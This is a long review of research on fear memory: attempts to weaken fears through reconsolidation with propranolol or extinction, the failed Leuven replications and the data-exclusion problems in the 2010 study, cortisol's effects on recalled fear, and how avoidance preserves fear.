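The 2014 version of the claim can be refuted because it specifies the number of reminders in advance. After alternating shocks, propranolol should work following two harmless reminders, but not following one or four. Stemerding and colleagues tested this and found that propranolol had no more effect after two reminders than after one or four.

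They also checked roughly whether the reminder had surprised anyone. In the original experiment, volunteers who experienced a prediction error expected the shock less on the third day than at the end of learning. In the repeat, expectancy did not fall in any group as a whole, so a defender of the original result could argue that no prediction error took place. But it did fall in 13 of the 31 people who had two reminders, and their startle did not differ from that of the other 18. The researchers note that this division is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody knows how large a fall in expectancy should count.

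Explanations that come after a failure are harder to test. Bos and colleagues suggest that their students were never sure when to expect a shock, so a missing one hardly surprised them. Chalkia and colleagues consider the opposite, that a missing shock was too surprising after shocks on all six earlier trials, but give two reasons to doubt it: an Amsterdam experiment had succeeded with a shock on every trial, and expectancy had fallen in their volunteers about as much as in the successful studies. Stemerding and colleagues suggest that there may have been no prediction error, or one so large that volunteers stored a separate memory, or that the fear may have been too strong to change. If too little surprise and too much surprise both produce the same null result, and researchers decide afterwards which it was, no experiment can refute the theory. Schroyens and colleagues, by contrast, wrote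 that the known boundary conditions could not readily explain their result.

In *Fear Acquisition and Prediction Error in Memory Updating*, Paul and Asthana (2025) reviewed 37 articles on healthy people. They conclude that a prediction error can help change a fear memory, but that reconsolidation does not depend on how often the shock followed the cue during learning. This makes shock frequency a weaker explanation for the failures.

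Boundary conditions are better supported in rats, where researchers can switch the conditions on and off. In *Using Extinction-Renewal to Circumvent the Memory Strength Boundary Condition*, rats feared a tone so strongly that midazolam, a sedative that can disrupt reconsolidation, had no effect after a reminder. Midazolam worked if the rats first went through extinction to the tone, but not if they went through extinction to the box alone. Another drug, ifenprodil, blocks a receptor that seems necessary for a memory to become changeable. If a rat receives ifenprodil before the reminder, midazolam no longer causes amnesia, although the rat shows normal fear during the reminder. Researchers studying people have no equivalent of ifenprodil and still lack an independent sign that a memory has become changeable.

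### Erased, or impossible to retrieve

Some researchers doubt that these drugs destroy a memory even when they work, a view that predates the modern experiments. In 1972, Miller and Springer showed that rats that had forgotten a shock after a seizure could remember it if they received another shock as a reminder. In 1975, Hinderliter and colleagues caused amnesia in rats by chilling them, and reversed it by chilling them again before the test.

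Experiments by Gisquet-Verrier and colleagues in 2015 most directly challenge the idea that the drug destroys the memory. As Chalkia and colleagues recount, rats got a shock when they left a white compartment and afterwards avoided leaving it. Two days later the experimenters put them back briefly as a reminder and injected them with cycloheximide, which blocks protein production much as anisomycin does. When tested another two days later, the rats no longer avoided leaving the compartment. But rats given a second injection of cycloheximide before the test avoided leaving again, so the first injection had not destroyed the memory.

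The researchers then replaced cycloheximide with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill but does not stop them from making proteins. It also caused amnesia after a reminder, and a second dose again reversed the amnesia. The rats had drunk sugar water before the reminder, and they learned to avoid its taste because of the illness, so their brains could still store new memories.

The proposed explanation is that a recalled memory comes to include the animal's current internal state. A rat that feels drugged just after the reminder stores that feeling as part of the memory, and later needs the same feeling to retrieve it. This explains the no-reminder control as well as erasure does, because a memory that is not active cannot take in the drugged feeling. It also weakens the evidence from the return-of-fear tests. Waiting a week or moving a rat to a new box does not make it feel drugged, so it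 could fail to retrieve an intact memory in either test.

In people the explanation is less convincing, because they barely notice 40 mg of propranolol. In the Leuven experiment, 73% of the volunteers thought they had taken a placebo on the second day, and most of them were wrong. Chalkia and colleagues nevertheless designed the experiment to test the explanation by giving one group a second dose of propranolol before the final test. This should have restored the fear if the first dose had only hidden it, but the first dose had no lasting effect, so there was nothing to restore. The second dose did reduce startle at everything during the extinction session, including the safe spider, so propranolol can make people look less afraid for a few hours without changing what they have learned.

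Alfei, De Gruy and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent Reconsolidation Interference Without Generalized Amnesia*, found another way to reveal a memory that seemed lost. They gave rats shocks in one box. The next day, they put the rats in a second box, similar enough to frighten them, and then injected them with midazolam. When the rats returned to the second box, they were less afraid than untreated rats, but their fear of the first box had not diminished. If midazolam had destroyed the original memory, the rats should have been less afraid in both boxes.

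The rats might instead have formed a separate memory of the second box, which midazolam then stopped from consolidating. Alfei and colleagues tested this and found that midazolam did not prevent a new fear memory from consolidating. The drug caused amnesia when given just after the reminder but not six hours later, the amnesia appeared the next day but not within a few hours, and ifenprodil prevented the amnesia. These results met all the usual criteria for disrupted reconsolidation, but the original fear was still there, so those criteria evidently cannot establish that a memory has gone.

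The result matters for therapy because therapists can rarely take patients back to where their fear began. A veteran who takes propranolol and watches a battle scene from a war film might lose his fear of war films but keep most of his other fears.

### Trials with patients

The most encouraging trial is by Brunet, Saumier and colleagues (2018), who treated 60 people with PTSD once a week for six weeks. Each patient took propranolol or a placebo about 90 minutes before recalling the trauma. In the first session, the patient wrote an account of the worst moments in the present tense, including at least five bodily sensations. In the remaining sessions, the patient read it aloud for 10 to 20 minutes, as if the event were happening again.

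Both groups improved, and the propranolol group improved more. On a clinician-rated symptom scale, the average change was 1.76 standard deviations with propranolol and 1.25 with placebo. The gap was much wider on the patients' own checklist, at 2.74 against 0.55. Psychiatric News' *Propranolol May Help PTSD Patients* (2018) reports that six months later, the propranolol group scored 52.0 on the clinician's scale and 38.4 on the checklist, compared with 69.2 and 69.0 for the placebo group. Lower scores mean milder symptoms.

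Roullet and colleagues (2021) tried nearly the same treatment on 66 patients, with the same doses and readings of 3 to 10 minutes. *Pharmacological memory modulation to augment trauma-focused psychotherapy for PTSD* reports no significant difference between propranolol and placebo a week after the last session. Three months later, among patients who had begun with more severe symptoms, those given propranolol had continued to improve and those given placebo had got worse. This result comes from part of the sample, so it needs to be tested in a separate trial.

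Neither trial had a group that took propranolol without recalling the trauma. The rat experiments and the 2009 experiment both relied on that control, and without it the benefit might come from something other than reconsolidation. Reading a frightening story aloud week after week is a kind of exposure therapy, and propranolol may make the exposure easier to bear. The large improvement on placebo in the Brunet trial suggests that the reading helps considerably even without the drug.

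Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment*, combined seven trials with 251 people. In the pooled data, bad outcomes were about a third less common with propranolol (relative risk 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). But in four of the trials, doctors gave the drug within two days of the trauma to prevent PTSD, so those trials concern the consolidation of a new memory, not the reconsolidation of an old one. Some were also very small. In one, 1 of 10 people on propranolol had PTSD after a month, compared with 6 of 20 on placebo. Two months later, 1 of 11 on propranolol and 2 of 15 on placebo had it.

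Only three of the seven trials involved recalling an old trauma, the two by Brunet and Roullet and one in Nepal. In the Nepal trial, patients took either weekly propranolol with recall or daily paroxetine, an antidepressant. Both groups improved, but without a placebo group we can't tell how much either drug contributed. We can therefore learn little about reconsolidation from the combined figure of 0.65. Li and colleagues consider the evidence inadequate to establish propranolol as a reliable treatment.

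The evidence on phobias is also mixed. Soeter and Kindt reported in 2015 that phobic behaviour changed abruptly after a reminder followed by propranolol, but Stemerding and colleagues count a later pilot study on fear of public speaking among the failures. In *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* (2022), Steenen, Su and colleagues randomised 52 people who were very afraid of having teeth removed. Before the first extraction, each person took 80 mg of propranolol or a placebo and recalled the experience that had started or worsened the fear. They took another 40 mg or placebo after the operation. A month later, dental anxiety scores had fallen from 32.1 to 29.1 with propranolol and from 31.6 to 27.1 with placebo, so the drug had no benefit.

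This trial also has limitations. Only 36 people completed it, and only 10 of them had a diagnosable phobia at screening. Participants had a real extraction an hour after recalling the old memory. That is a long and possibly painful reminder, which could have extinguished some of the fear or added to it, depending on how it went.

After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, French hospitals set up a much larger project, Paris MEM, to test whether they could offer the PTSD treatment quickly and on a large scale. Assistance Publique - Hôpitaux de Paris registered it as a phase 3 trial of propranolol and usual care, *Using Reconsolidation Blockade to Treat Trauma Related Disorders After Paris Attacks*, which is now complete. A comparison with usual care can show whether the whole package helps patients, but cannot isolate the effect of propranolol. Mallet, Chick and colleagues (2022) reported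 in a preliminary study from the project, *Memory reconsolidation impairment using the β-adrenergic receptor blocker propranolol reduces nightmare severity*, that patients' nightmares became milder and sometimes stopped. They call for a randomised controlled trial to confirm this.

The treatment is now trademarked as Reconsolidation Therapy, and researchers are trying it on new groups, such as people who have both PTSD and the chronic pain condition fibromyalgia. *Impact of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Management Through Reconsolidation Therapy on Fibromyalgia Syndrome* describes a version in which patients may add details to their story each week, but nothing in the sessions deliberately contradicts what they expect. If a prediction error is essential, that could be a serious omission. The Douglas Mental Health University Institute in Canada has registered a placebo-controlled trial, *Comparing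 Standard vs. Modified Reconsolidation Blockade for the Treatment of Psychological Trauma*, that has "mismatch" among its keywords. The registry listed the trial as not yet recruiting in early 2026.

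## Extinction after a reminder, and its failed replication

If a reminder makes a memory changeable, a drug may not be necessary to change it. In 2009, Monfils and colleagues proposed using extinction training while the memory was changeable. On their account, the training would write "no shock" into the original fear memory, leaving no separate fear memory that could return.

*Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* describes the experiment, in which rats learned that a tone came before a shock. A day later, they heard the tone once without a shock, then went through ordinary extinction after ten minutes, one hour or six hours. Six hours should have been too long, as it had been for anisomycin. When extinction began within an hour of the reminder, fear did not return with time, after extra shocks or in a different box. It did return in rats that had waited six hours or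 had no reminder. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* adds that the rats that began extinction within an hour of the reminder were harder to retrain to fear the tone.

A reminder is one presentation of the tone without a shock, and so is the first trial of ordinary extinction. The only real difference is the pause that follows the reminder, so it isn't obvious why the first trial of ordinary extinction doesn't make the memory changeable too. In some later rat experiments, extinction worked better when the extra presentation of the tone came after it, which the theory can't easily explain.

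### The first experiment with people

Schiller, Monfils and colleagues (2010), in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, tried the procedure on people. On the first day, 65 volunteers saw a blue and a yellow square, and a mild shock to the wrist followed one of them on 38% of its appearances. On the second day, everyone went through extinction. Ten minutes before it began, 20 of them saw the shock-paired square once as a reminder. Another 23 saw it six hours before, and 22 had no reminder.

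On the third day, the volunteers saw both squares again without shocks. The researchers measured recovery as the rise in the extra skin-conductance response to the danger square from the last extinction trial to the first trial of that day. The rise was significant in the six-hour and no-reminder groups, but not in the ten-minute group.

About a year later, 19 of the 65 participants came back, eight of them from the ten-minute group. The researchers combined the other 11 into one group, gave everyone four shocks without any squares, and then showed the squares again. Fear returned in the combined group but not in the ten-minute group. This was weak evidence because there were so few people. The test of whether the two groups had changed differently also fell just short of significance, even though it was one-tailed.

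A second experiment, with 18 volunteers, used two danger squares but included only one in the reminder. After four shocks on the third day, the volunteers again feared the other square but not the one in the reminder. This suggested that a therapist could choose which memory to change. The method also seemed easy to adopt, since it would add only a brief reminder and a ten-minute break to exposure therapy.

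### The Leuven replication

In *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) repeated the first experiment at the university in Leuven where the preregistered propranolol experiment had also failed. They left out the six-hour group because the theory predicts it will behave like the group with no reminder. The journal *Cortex* reviewed their plan before they collected any data and agreed to publish the result whatever it was.

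They used a power calculation to choose their sample size. An earlier meta-analysis had estimated that the reminder reduced spontaneous recovery in humans by 0.53 standard deviations. A one-tailed test with 62 people per group has a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The original experiment had found a larger effect, of 0.73 standard deviations.

The researchers recruited 246 people and could analyse 124 of them. They excluded 82 who showed no sign of learning the difference between the squares, 15 who showed no sign of extinction, and 25 for other reasons, such as missed sessions, equipment faults and medical conditions. Both remaining groups learned the fear and lost it in extinction. The table gives the extra response to the danger square, scaled to each person's response to the shock.

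| Test | Group | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | reminder | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Next day | no reminder | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| After four extra shocks | reminder | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| After four extra shocks | no reminder | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Fear returned in both groups the next day. It returned slightly more in the people who'd had the reminder, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.35). The extra shocks, given later on the third day rather than after a year, also brought fear back about equally in both groups (p = 0.93). A second method of scoring skin conductance gave the same result.

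The experiment can't exclude a small benefit from the reminder. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a reduction in recovery of about 0.06 to an increase of about 0.16. A reduction of 0.06 would still leave more than half of the fear that returned without a reminder, far short of the original claim that the reminder prevented recovery.

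### Exclusions in the original experiment

Within a month of starting, the Leuven team found that about three quarters of its first 35 volunteers had to be excluded under the 2010 paper's criteria because they failed to learn or to extinguish the fear. The 2010 paper reported excluding 8% of its volunteers for these reasons. The Leuven team stopped testing and asked the original authors for their data, which arrived five months later. McIntosh and Chambers (2020) describe these events from the journal's side in *The three R's of scientific integrity*.

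Schiller then told the journal that the six exclusions in the paper covered only people who had completed all three days. The researchers had also left out about half of everyone who enrolled, making "a judgment call" after seeing data from the first or second day. Schiller and her senior colleague Elizabeth Phelps tried to turn these judgments into rules. Their best attempt, a list of 11 conditions, matched 93% of the decisions, and the Leuven team used it for the rest of the replication.

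In 2018 Schiller, Monfils and colleagues published a correction to their original study, *Addendum*, in *Nature*. As Chalkia and colleagues describe it, they acknowledged that 126 people had taken part in the first experiment, not 71. They also listed criteria that described the final sample, but they had not used these to decide whom to keep. Three people in the original analysis fail the criteria, and nine people they had excluded meet them. In the second experiment, they had excluded 52 of 70 people.

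Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) ran seven sets of analyses on the original data and published them in a verification report with the same main title as the 2010 paper. When they excluded the same people as the 2010 paper, they reproduced most of the results of the first experiment. When they applied any consistent exclusion rule, including keeping everyone, fear returned to much the same degree with and without a timely reminder. They could not repeat this check for the second experiment because data were missing for many of the excluded people. Even among the 18 people in the published analysis, they could not confirm the reported difference between the two danger squares.

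McIntosh and Chambers credit the original authors with acknowledging the problems and sharing their data, but conclude that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect in people. *Cortex* published a one-page corrigendum to the verification report in 2021.

### How exclusions can create a result

Researchers have a sensible reason to exclude people who fail to learn the fear, since those people have no fear to lose, but there is no agreed way to identify them. Lonsdorf, Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues (2019), in *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions in fear conditioning*, use examples from the field to illustrate how much the choice of criterion can affect the results.

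Part of the problem is that single readings of skin conductance are noisy. Suppose a volunteer's true extra response to the danger square is 0.10 on both days, but individual readings vary between 0.00 and 0.20. If researchers keep her only because her last extinction reading happened to be 0.00, her expected reading the next day is still 0.10, so she will seem to have recovered some fear although her memory has not changed. A fixed rule applied to both groups should produce about the same false recovery in each, so it largely cancels out in the comparison. If people who have seen the data decide case by case whom to keep, it may not cancel out, even when nobody intends to mislead.

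Excluding people whose fear doesn't extinguish carries another risk, because extinction takes place after the reminder. If the reminder changes how people respond during extinction, even a fixed exclusion rule will remove different kinds of people from each group, and random assignment will no longer ensure that the groups are comparable.

The rules also affect who is left in the sample. In the list the Leuven team used, the required difference in response between the squares was 0.1 microsiemens (a unit of skin conductance) divided by the person's average response to the shock. People who react strongly to shocks could therefore pass with a smaller difference, so someone whose average response was 1 needed a difference of 0.1, while someone whose average was 0.5 needed 0.2. Volunteers had to meet only one of six criteria to pass the learning test, yet a third of all recruits failed. A shock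 followed the danger square on only 6 of its 16 appearances, which makes the connection hard to notice.

The Leuven experiment used the same shock rate and nearly the same selection as the original, so its final sample should have contained many people who learn quickly from such sparse information. That makes it harder to defend the effect by arguing that it exists only in such people.

### Other attempts to repeat the effect

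Before the replication, the main statistical support for the effect was a 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* reports that they found a small-to-moderate benefit in people, of 0.40 standard deviations. They found no significant benefit for learned fear in animals, even though the idea began with research on rats. The benefit was large for animals' memories of rewards.

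The meta-analysis's result for humans rests on little data. Chalkia and colleagues point out that it included eight fear-conditioning studies, only three of which tested spontaneous recovery. Of these, only the 2010 experiment had found that a reminder prevented recovery. In another, by Meir Drexler and colleagues, fear returned in both groups, and they responded about equally on the final day. But the meta-analysis subtracted each group's level at the end of extinction, and these levels differed slightly. The group without a reminder therefore appeared to have recovered more, and the study counted as a benefit of 0.59 from the reminder. Smaller studies also tended to show larger effects, which can mean that small studies with null results went unpublished, although a statistical check for this led to no adjustment.

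*Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* (Oyarzún, Lopez-Barroso and colleagues, 2012) was the first successful replication from another laboratory. The researchers used unpleasant sounds instead of shocks to teach 17 people to fear two pictures, and reminded each person of only one. After the sounds were played again on the third day, people responded more strongly to the picture they had not been reminded of (p = 0.004). The increase in their response to that picture since extinction was just short of significant (p = 0.055).

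Two experiments by Soeter and Kindt had already failed to find the effect, and Oyarzún and colleagues suggested several reasons. Those experiments used pictures of spiders, which people may be especially slow to stop fearing, and a shock followed the danger picture at least 75% of the time. They also measured startle with loud noises, which can themselves be frightening, and asked volunteers to rate their expectations or distress throughout. Any of these might have made the memory harder to change. The Leuven replication also failed, even though it used plain squares and infrequent shocks, with no startle noises and no ratings during the trials.

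Other failed replications are also hard to explain by who took part. Golkar, Bellander and colleagues (2012), in *Are fear memories erasable*, used frightened faces in one experiment and neutral pictures in another, and the reminder made no difference in either. The experiment with faces had 19 volunteers, and its startle result stayed the same when the researchers excluded the six who had not clearly learned or extinguished the fear. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* measured how much people's pupils widened, and its main analysis excluded nobody for failing to learn. Applying the criteria from the 2018 correction removed 11 people from the pupil analysis, but there was still no difference between the cue in the reminder and the other danger cue.

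Some positive results go beyond skin conductance. *Disruption of Memory Reconsolidation Erases a Fear Memory Trace in the Human Amygdala* reports a follow-up to one successful experiment, in which researchers in Uppsala retested 20 of their 22 volunteers after 18 months. Amygdala activity on the third day of the original experiment predicted how much fear returned, but 20 people is a small sample for brain-imaging research. Trials with anxious or phobic people have mostly shown no benefit from the reminder, with one exception by Telch and colleagues.

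The evidence from rats is similarly mixed. Luyten and Beckers tried to reproduce the 2009 experiment directly in 2017 and found no benefit. But *Preventing the return of fear using reconsolidation updating and methylene blue* reports that rats given a reminder froze less after extra shocks, whether or not extinction had gone well. Differences between individual rats may explain some of the conflicting results. When Shumake and colleagues reanalysed older data from 215 rats, they found seven patterns of response. Only two of these, which together covered a third of the rats, involved a lasting loss of fear. Nobody knows whether people show the same patterns.

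Overall, the human evidence is against a large or dependable effect. The Leuven experiment deserves more weight than any single positive result because it was bigger and its researchers fixed the analysis in advance. A small effect, or one that appears only in certain people, remains possible.

### An effect within half an hour

Schiller has continued to work on the procedure. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, she, Ni, Wang and other colleagues asked whether a reminder also has an effect soon after extinction. Reconsolidation should take hours, so an effect within minutes would need a different explanation.

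In Ni and colleagues' first experiment, with 57 adults, a reminder before extinction reduced the fear that returned about 30 minutes after extinction. The second, with 79 adults, used two danger cues and reminded people of one. After 30 minutes, people showed less fear of both cues. After six hours, the reminder had no effect. After 24 hours, people showed less fear only of the cue in the reminder, as in the 2010 study. In the third, with 75 adults, the researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control, and the 30-minute effect disappeared. They conclude that the brain suppresses fear at first and changes the memory itself later.

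The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' objections with the paper. One reviewer found the study well designed and the evidence about the prefrontal cortex solid, but saw no evidence that the short-term effect involves changing a memory. People may simply show less fear for a while. The reviewer also asked why the first trial of ordinary extinction does not have the same effect.

The other reviewer thought the second experiment might have failed to replicate the first. If the cue without a reminder provokes as little fear as the cue with one, the reminder may have done nothing. The reviewer also questioned what the volunteers had learned. During learning, their response to the safe cue fell, while their response to the danger cues did not rise. A difference score can therefore change because of the safe cue, so a smaller score does not necessarily mean a weaker memory of danger.

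The paper acknowledges the Leuven failures and suggests that the reminder works only when people attribute the old shocks and the new safe trials to the same hidden cause. The reviewers replied that the paper doesn't explain why a ten-minute pause would lead people to do so.

### Weak shocks in place of none

In ordinary extinction, an animal that expects a painful shock gets none, which produces a large prediction error. If a large error leads the brain to form a new memory, a smaller one might be better at changing the old memory. Popik, Amorim and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Shifting from fear to safety through deconditioning-update* by giving rats very weak shocks where extinction would have given none.

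The rats first heard five tones, each ending with a 0.5-milliamp shock. Two days later, two groups began four daily sessions in a different box, with three tones in each session. One group received a 0.1-milliamp shock at the end of each tone, and the other heard the tones without shocks. A third group stayed in their home cages. At the test, the weak-shock rats froze about 70% less than the rats that had heard the tones without shocks. They were still less afraid in the original box the next day and at another test about three weeks later.

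The simple Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite. A weak shock would put λ above 0, say at 0.2, so the association would settle at 0.2, whereas ordinary extinction would bring it toward 0.

Popik and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations, including that the rats had merely become used to shocks. Weak shocks without the tone did not reduce the rats' fear of it, and neither did tones and weak shocks presented at separate times. The strength of the new shock also mattered, since shocks of 0.3 milliamps left the rats more afraid than ordinary extinction did. Relearning was also weaker in female rats that had gone through the weak-shock sessions. After the researchers paired the tone with full-strength shocks again, these rats froze less at the next test than the others did.

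The first experiment's comparison with extinction is weaker than it looks. Twelve tones over four days is a short course of extinction, and the rats that heard them without shocks were still quite afraid at the end, so they had lost little fear that could return. Two later experiments are more persuasive. One tested a memory that was 40 days old and the other used original shocks twice as strong, both of which usually make a fear memory harder to change. In both, fear returned after ordinary extinction and stayed low after weak shocks. The timing of the sessions also seems important. One session with weak shocks had no detectable benefit, and when the researchers put all twelve tones into a single long session, the groups hardly differed.

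A related method, gradual extinction, has reduced the return of fear in rodents. *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal of electrodermal conditional responses* describes an attempt to test it in people. At the end of extinction, volunteers in the gradual group still responded more to the danger cue and expected a shock after it. Their fear had not gone away, so the researchers could not test whether it would return.

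## How fear persists or grows: stress hormones and avoidance

If recalling a memory makes it changeable, recall could also strengthen it. Someone who keeps going over a car crash while upset might add to the fear each time, which would help explain why a single event can frighten a person for decades. Fear can also last simply because a person who always avoids a danger never finds out that it has gone.

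### Strengthening a memory after recall

Jane Taylor and her colleagues at Yale tested the first possibility on rats in 2006. They worked with protein kinase A (PKA), an enzyme that helps nerve cells switch on the genes required for lasting memory. Propranolol interferes with the same chain of events at an earlier step. When the researchers activated PKA in the amygdala after reminding rats of a learned fear, the rats were later more afraid. Activating it without a reminder did not have this effect, and blocking it after a reminder weakened the fear. BioSpace's *Activation Of A Protein Solidifies Fear Memory In The Brain* reports that activating PKA did not affect extinction, so the enzyme seems to act on the old memory and not on learning in general.

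Recalling a fear may be enough to strengthen it. In *Enhancement of fear memory by retrieval through reconsolidation*, Fukushima, Zhang and colleagues (2014) studied mice that had learned to avoid a place where they had received a shock. Reminders that did not cause extinction made the mice's memory stronger, even without a new shock. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain this, because under it a reminder without a shock can only weaken the association.

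In people, most of the work concerns cortisol, a hormone released under stress. Cortisol around the time of learning usually strengthens a new memory, so Meir Drexler, Merz and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum expected it to strengthen a recalled one too. In *Effects of Cortisol on Reconsolidation of Reactivated Fear Memories* (2015), they showed men three grey shapes. A shock followed two of them on 9 of 13 appearances and never followed the third. The next day, 13 men took 30 mg of cortisol, waited half an hour and saw one of the shock-paired shapes once, without a shock, as a reminder. Another 13 took a placebo before the same reminder, and 14 took cortisol without a reminder. On the third day, everyone went through extinction, received four shocks without any shapes, and saw the shapes again.

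After those shocks, the men who had received cortisol with a reminder responded more strongly to the shape in the reminder than to the other danger shape. The other two groups responded about equally to both. Cortisol therefore seemed to strengthen only the memory that was active when the men took it, much as a reminder had seemed to affect only one memory in Schiller and colleagues' work.

The experiment has a weakness. On the first trial of the third day, before extinction began, the men did not respond significantly more to the danger shapes than to the safe one, whichever group they were in. If cortisol had strengthened a fear memory, we might expect to see the effect on that trial. It appeared only later, in the difference between two single skin-conductance readings, which are noisy.

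In *Cortisol effects on fear memory reconsolidation in women*, Meir Drexler, Merz and colleagues (2016) repeated their experiment with women. They analysed data from 67 participants and found no difference between the groups. Oral contraceptive use made no difference either. The researchers suggest that changing levels of sex hormones hid the effect. They may be right, but a positive result in 40 men and a null result in 67 women do not establish a sex difference, and the first result could also have been due to chance.

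A third experiment replaced the pill with real stress. In *Stress disrupts the reconsolidation of fear memories in men* (Meir Drexler and Wolf, 2017), the volunteers held one hand in ice water for three minutes while a stern stranger watched and filmed them. The researchers expected stronger fear in the men who had combined stress with a reminder. Instead, these men's fear did not return after the extra shocks, while fear in the three control groups did.

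One possible reason is that ice water also releases adrenaline and other substances, while the pill adds only cortisol, and in very large amounts. In the 2015 experiment, the pill raised cortisol in saliva about sixteenfold, by some 235 nanomoles per litre, whereas stress researchers count a rise of 1.5 or 2.5 as a clear response. But the stress result is fragile too. Only 45 of the 72 men remained in the analysis, in groups of 10 to 13. The researchers had dropped men from the stress groups if their cortisol did not rise, and from the control groups if it did, which could have created a difference between the groups.

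The fourth experiment, *Reactivation of the Unconditioned Stimulus Inhibits the Return of Fear* (Meir Drexler, Merz and colleagues, 2019), used a shock as the reminder instead of a shape. Fifty men received a single shock at about 80% of its original strength, half of them after cortisol and half after a placebo. Another 25 took cortisol and had no reminder. The team hoped that cortisol would now strengthen fear more broadly, including fear of similar shapes, but again it did not. After the extra shocks, the response to the danger shape rose from 0.09 to 0.21 in the men without a reminder, but only from 0.08 to 0.10 and from 0.13 to 0.17 in the two groups that had one, and cortisol made no difference between those two groups.

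The evidence that cortisol strengthens a recalled fear in people comes from one group of 13 men. But Brueckner, Lass-Hennemann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortisol administration after extinction in a fear-conditioning paradigm with traumatic film clips*, gave 50 people cortisol or a placebo immediately after extinction, and cortisol prevented the return of fear. The Bochum group itself now recommends cortisol as an aid to exposure therapy in Meir Drexler, Merz and colleagues (2020), *Stress modulation of fear and extinction in psychopathology and treatment*. If cortisol strengthens whatever the brain is storing at the time, taking it should help after a successful session and might do harm after an upsetting one.

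### When the outcome gets worse, or time passes

Meir Drexler and colleagues think the weak shock in their 2019 experiment reduced fear because the men learned from it that the shock was not so bad. Psychologists call this revaluation. Fear of the blue square depends on how likely a shock seems and how unpleasant the person thinks it will be, so it can change without the person seeing the square again. Revaluation can also increase fear. In 1974 Robert Rescorla gave rats a cue followed by a weak shock, then later gave them stronger shocks without the cue. Afterward, the rats feared the cue more. Similarly, someone who is slightly wary of dogs after a nip might become terrified on learning that the dog could have had rabies.

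Revaluation does not explain the 2019 result very well, though. If the shock had become less frightening, the men should have responded less to the danger shape from the start of the third day, but they did not. The men without a reminder also differed in that they never wore the shock electrodes on the second day and had all taken cortisol.

*Unconditioned Stimulus Revaluation to Promote Conditioned Fear Extinction* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2014) provides a more direct test. In the experiment, 31 students learned that one shape came before an unpleasant sound at 100 decibels. The next day, they heard the sound three times without any shapes, 16 of them at 60 decibels and 15 at full volume. Extinction began 15 minutes later. Both groups expected the sound equally, but those who had heard the quieter version minded it less, as revaluation predicts, and sweated less when they saw the shape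 that had come before it.

Between the end of learning and the start of extinction, the full-volume group's response to the danger shape rose from 0.38 to 0.89, while the other group's stayed at about 0.7. Some of that rise may be a return to normal, because the full-volume group had started unusually low. The rise therefore doesn't establish that three more loud sounds made the fear grow. The experiment had no later test, so it can't show whether the benefit of the quieter sound lasts.

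Fear can also grow just with time, at least in some circumstances. Charles Pickens and colleagues reported in 2009 that rats trained with many pairings of tone and shock feared the tone more a month after training than two days after. Fear may also spread. Meir Drexler and colleagues cite work by Pollack and colleagues in which fear of one cue carried over more to similar cues as time passed. A person in this position now crosses the street to avoid other dogs too, even though their fear of the original dog hasn't grown.

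The psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed that fear can grow through a process he called incubation. In his theory, the fear reaction is unpleasant enough to act like another shock, so encountering the cue again without the shock can make the fear grow. Kimmel, Kearns and Anderson, in *Extinction instead of incubation following classical aversive conditioning in dogs*, paired a tone with a strong shock just once in each of two dogs. The tone alone then raised the dogs' blood pressure, but this response faded with repetition, came back four days later and faded again. This pattern is ordinary extinction with spontaneous recovery and doesn't support Eysenck's theory, though two dogs are too few to settle the question.

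### Escaping a danger that has gone

A fear can last without any of this if the person never tests it. Solomon (1964) describes a simple laboratory version in *Punishment*. A rat has five seconds to run from one end of an alley to a safe box before the floor delivers a shock, and it usually learns to run in time. It then receives no more shocks, so its experience stays the same even if the experimenter disconnects the electricity.

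The classic demonstration is an experiment with dogs that Solomon published in 1953 with Lyman Wynne and Leon Kamin. Each dog stood on one side of a box divided by a barrier. A signal came on, and ten seconds later a very strong shock ran through the floor unless the dog had jumped to the other side. Once the dogs were jumping reliably, the experimenters turned off the shock. After 200 more trials, the typical dog was still jumping, and jumping sooner after the signal than before.

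O. H. Mowrer's theory, the leading one at the time, did not easily explain this persistence. Mowrer held that the signal frightens the animal and that jumping ends the signal, so relief rewards the jump. But if no shock follows the signal, the fear should gradually fade, and the jumping should then stop. In many later experiments avoidance did fade this way, although sometimes only after a long time. Solomon's dogs may have persisted partly because their shocks had been unusually severe.

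Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the fear might survive because the jump acts as a second cue. Suppose the signal has a strength of 0.83 and the dog has learned that jumping cancels the danger, so the jump has a strength of −0.83. The two add up to 0, so the dog expects no shock, and none comes. With no prediction error, neither strength changes, however many times the dog jumps. An artificial agent that has learned to avoid a hazard can stay cautious for the same reason.

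Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, tested this in people. Volunteers learned that certain cues came before a shock and that pressing a button would prevent it. The researchers then showed one danger cue repeatedly without shocks, and only one group could press the button during this phase. Finally, everyone saw the cue with no button available. The group that had not had the button in the previous phase showed normal extinction, both in how much they said they expected a shock and in their skin conductance. The other group still expected a shock and still sweated, because the button had protected their fear from extinction.

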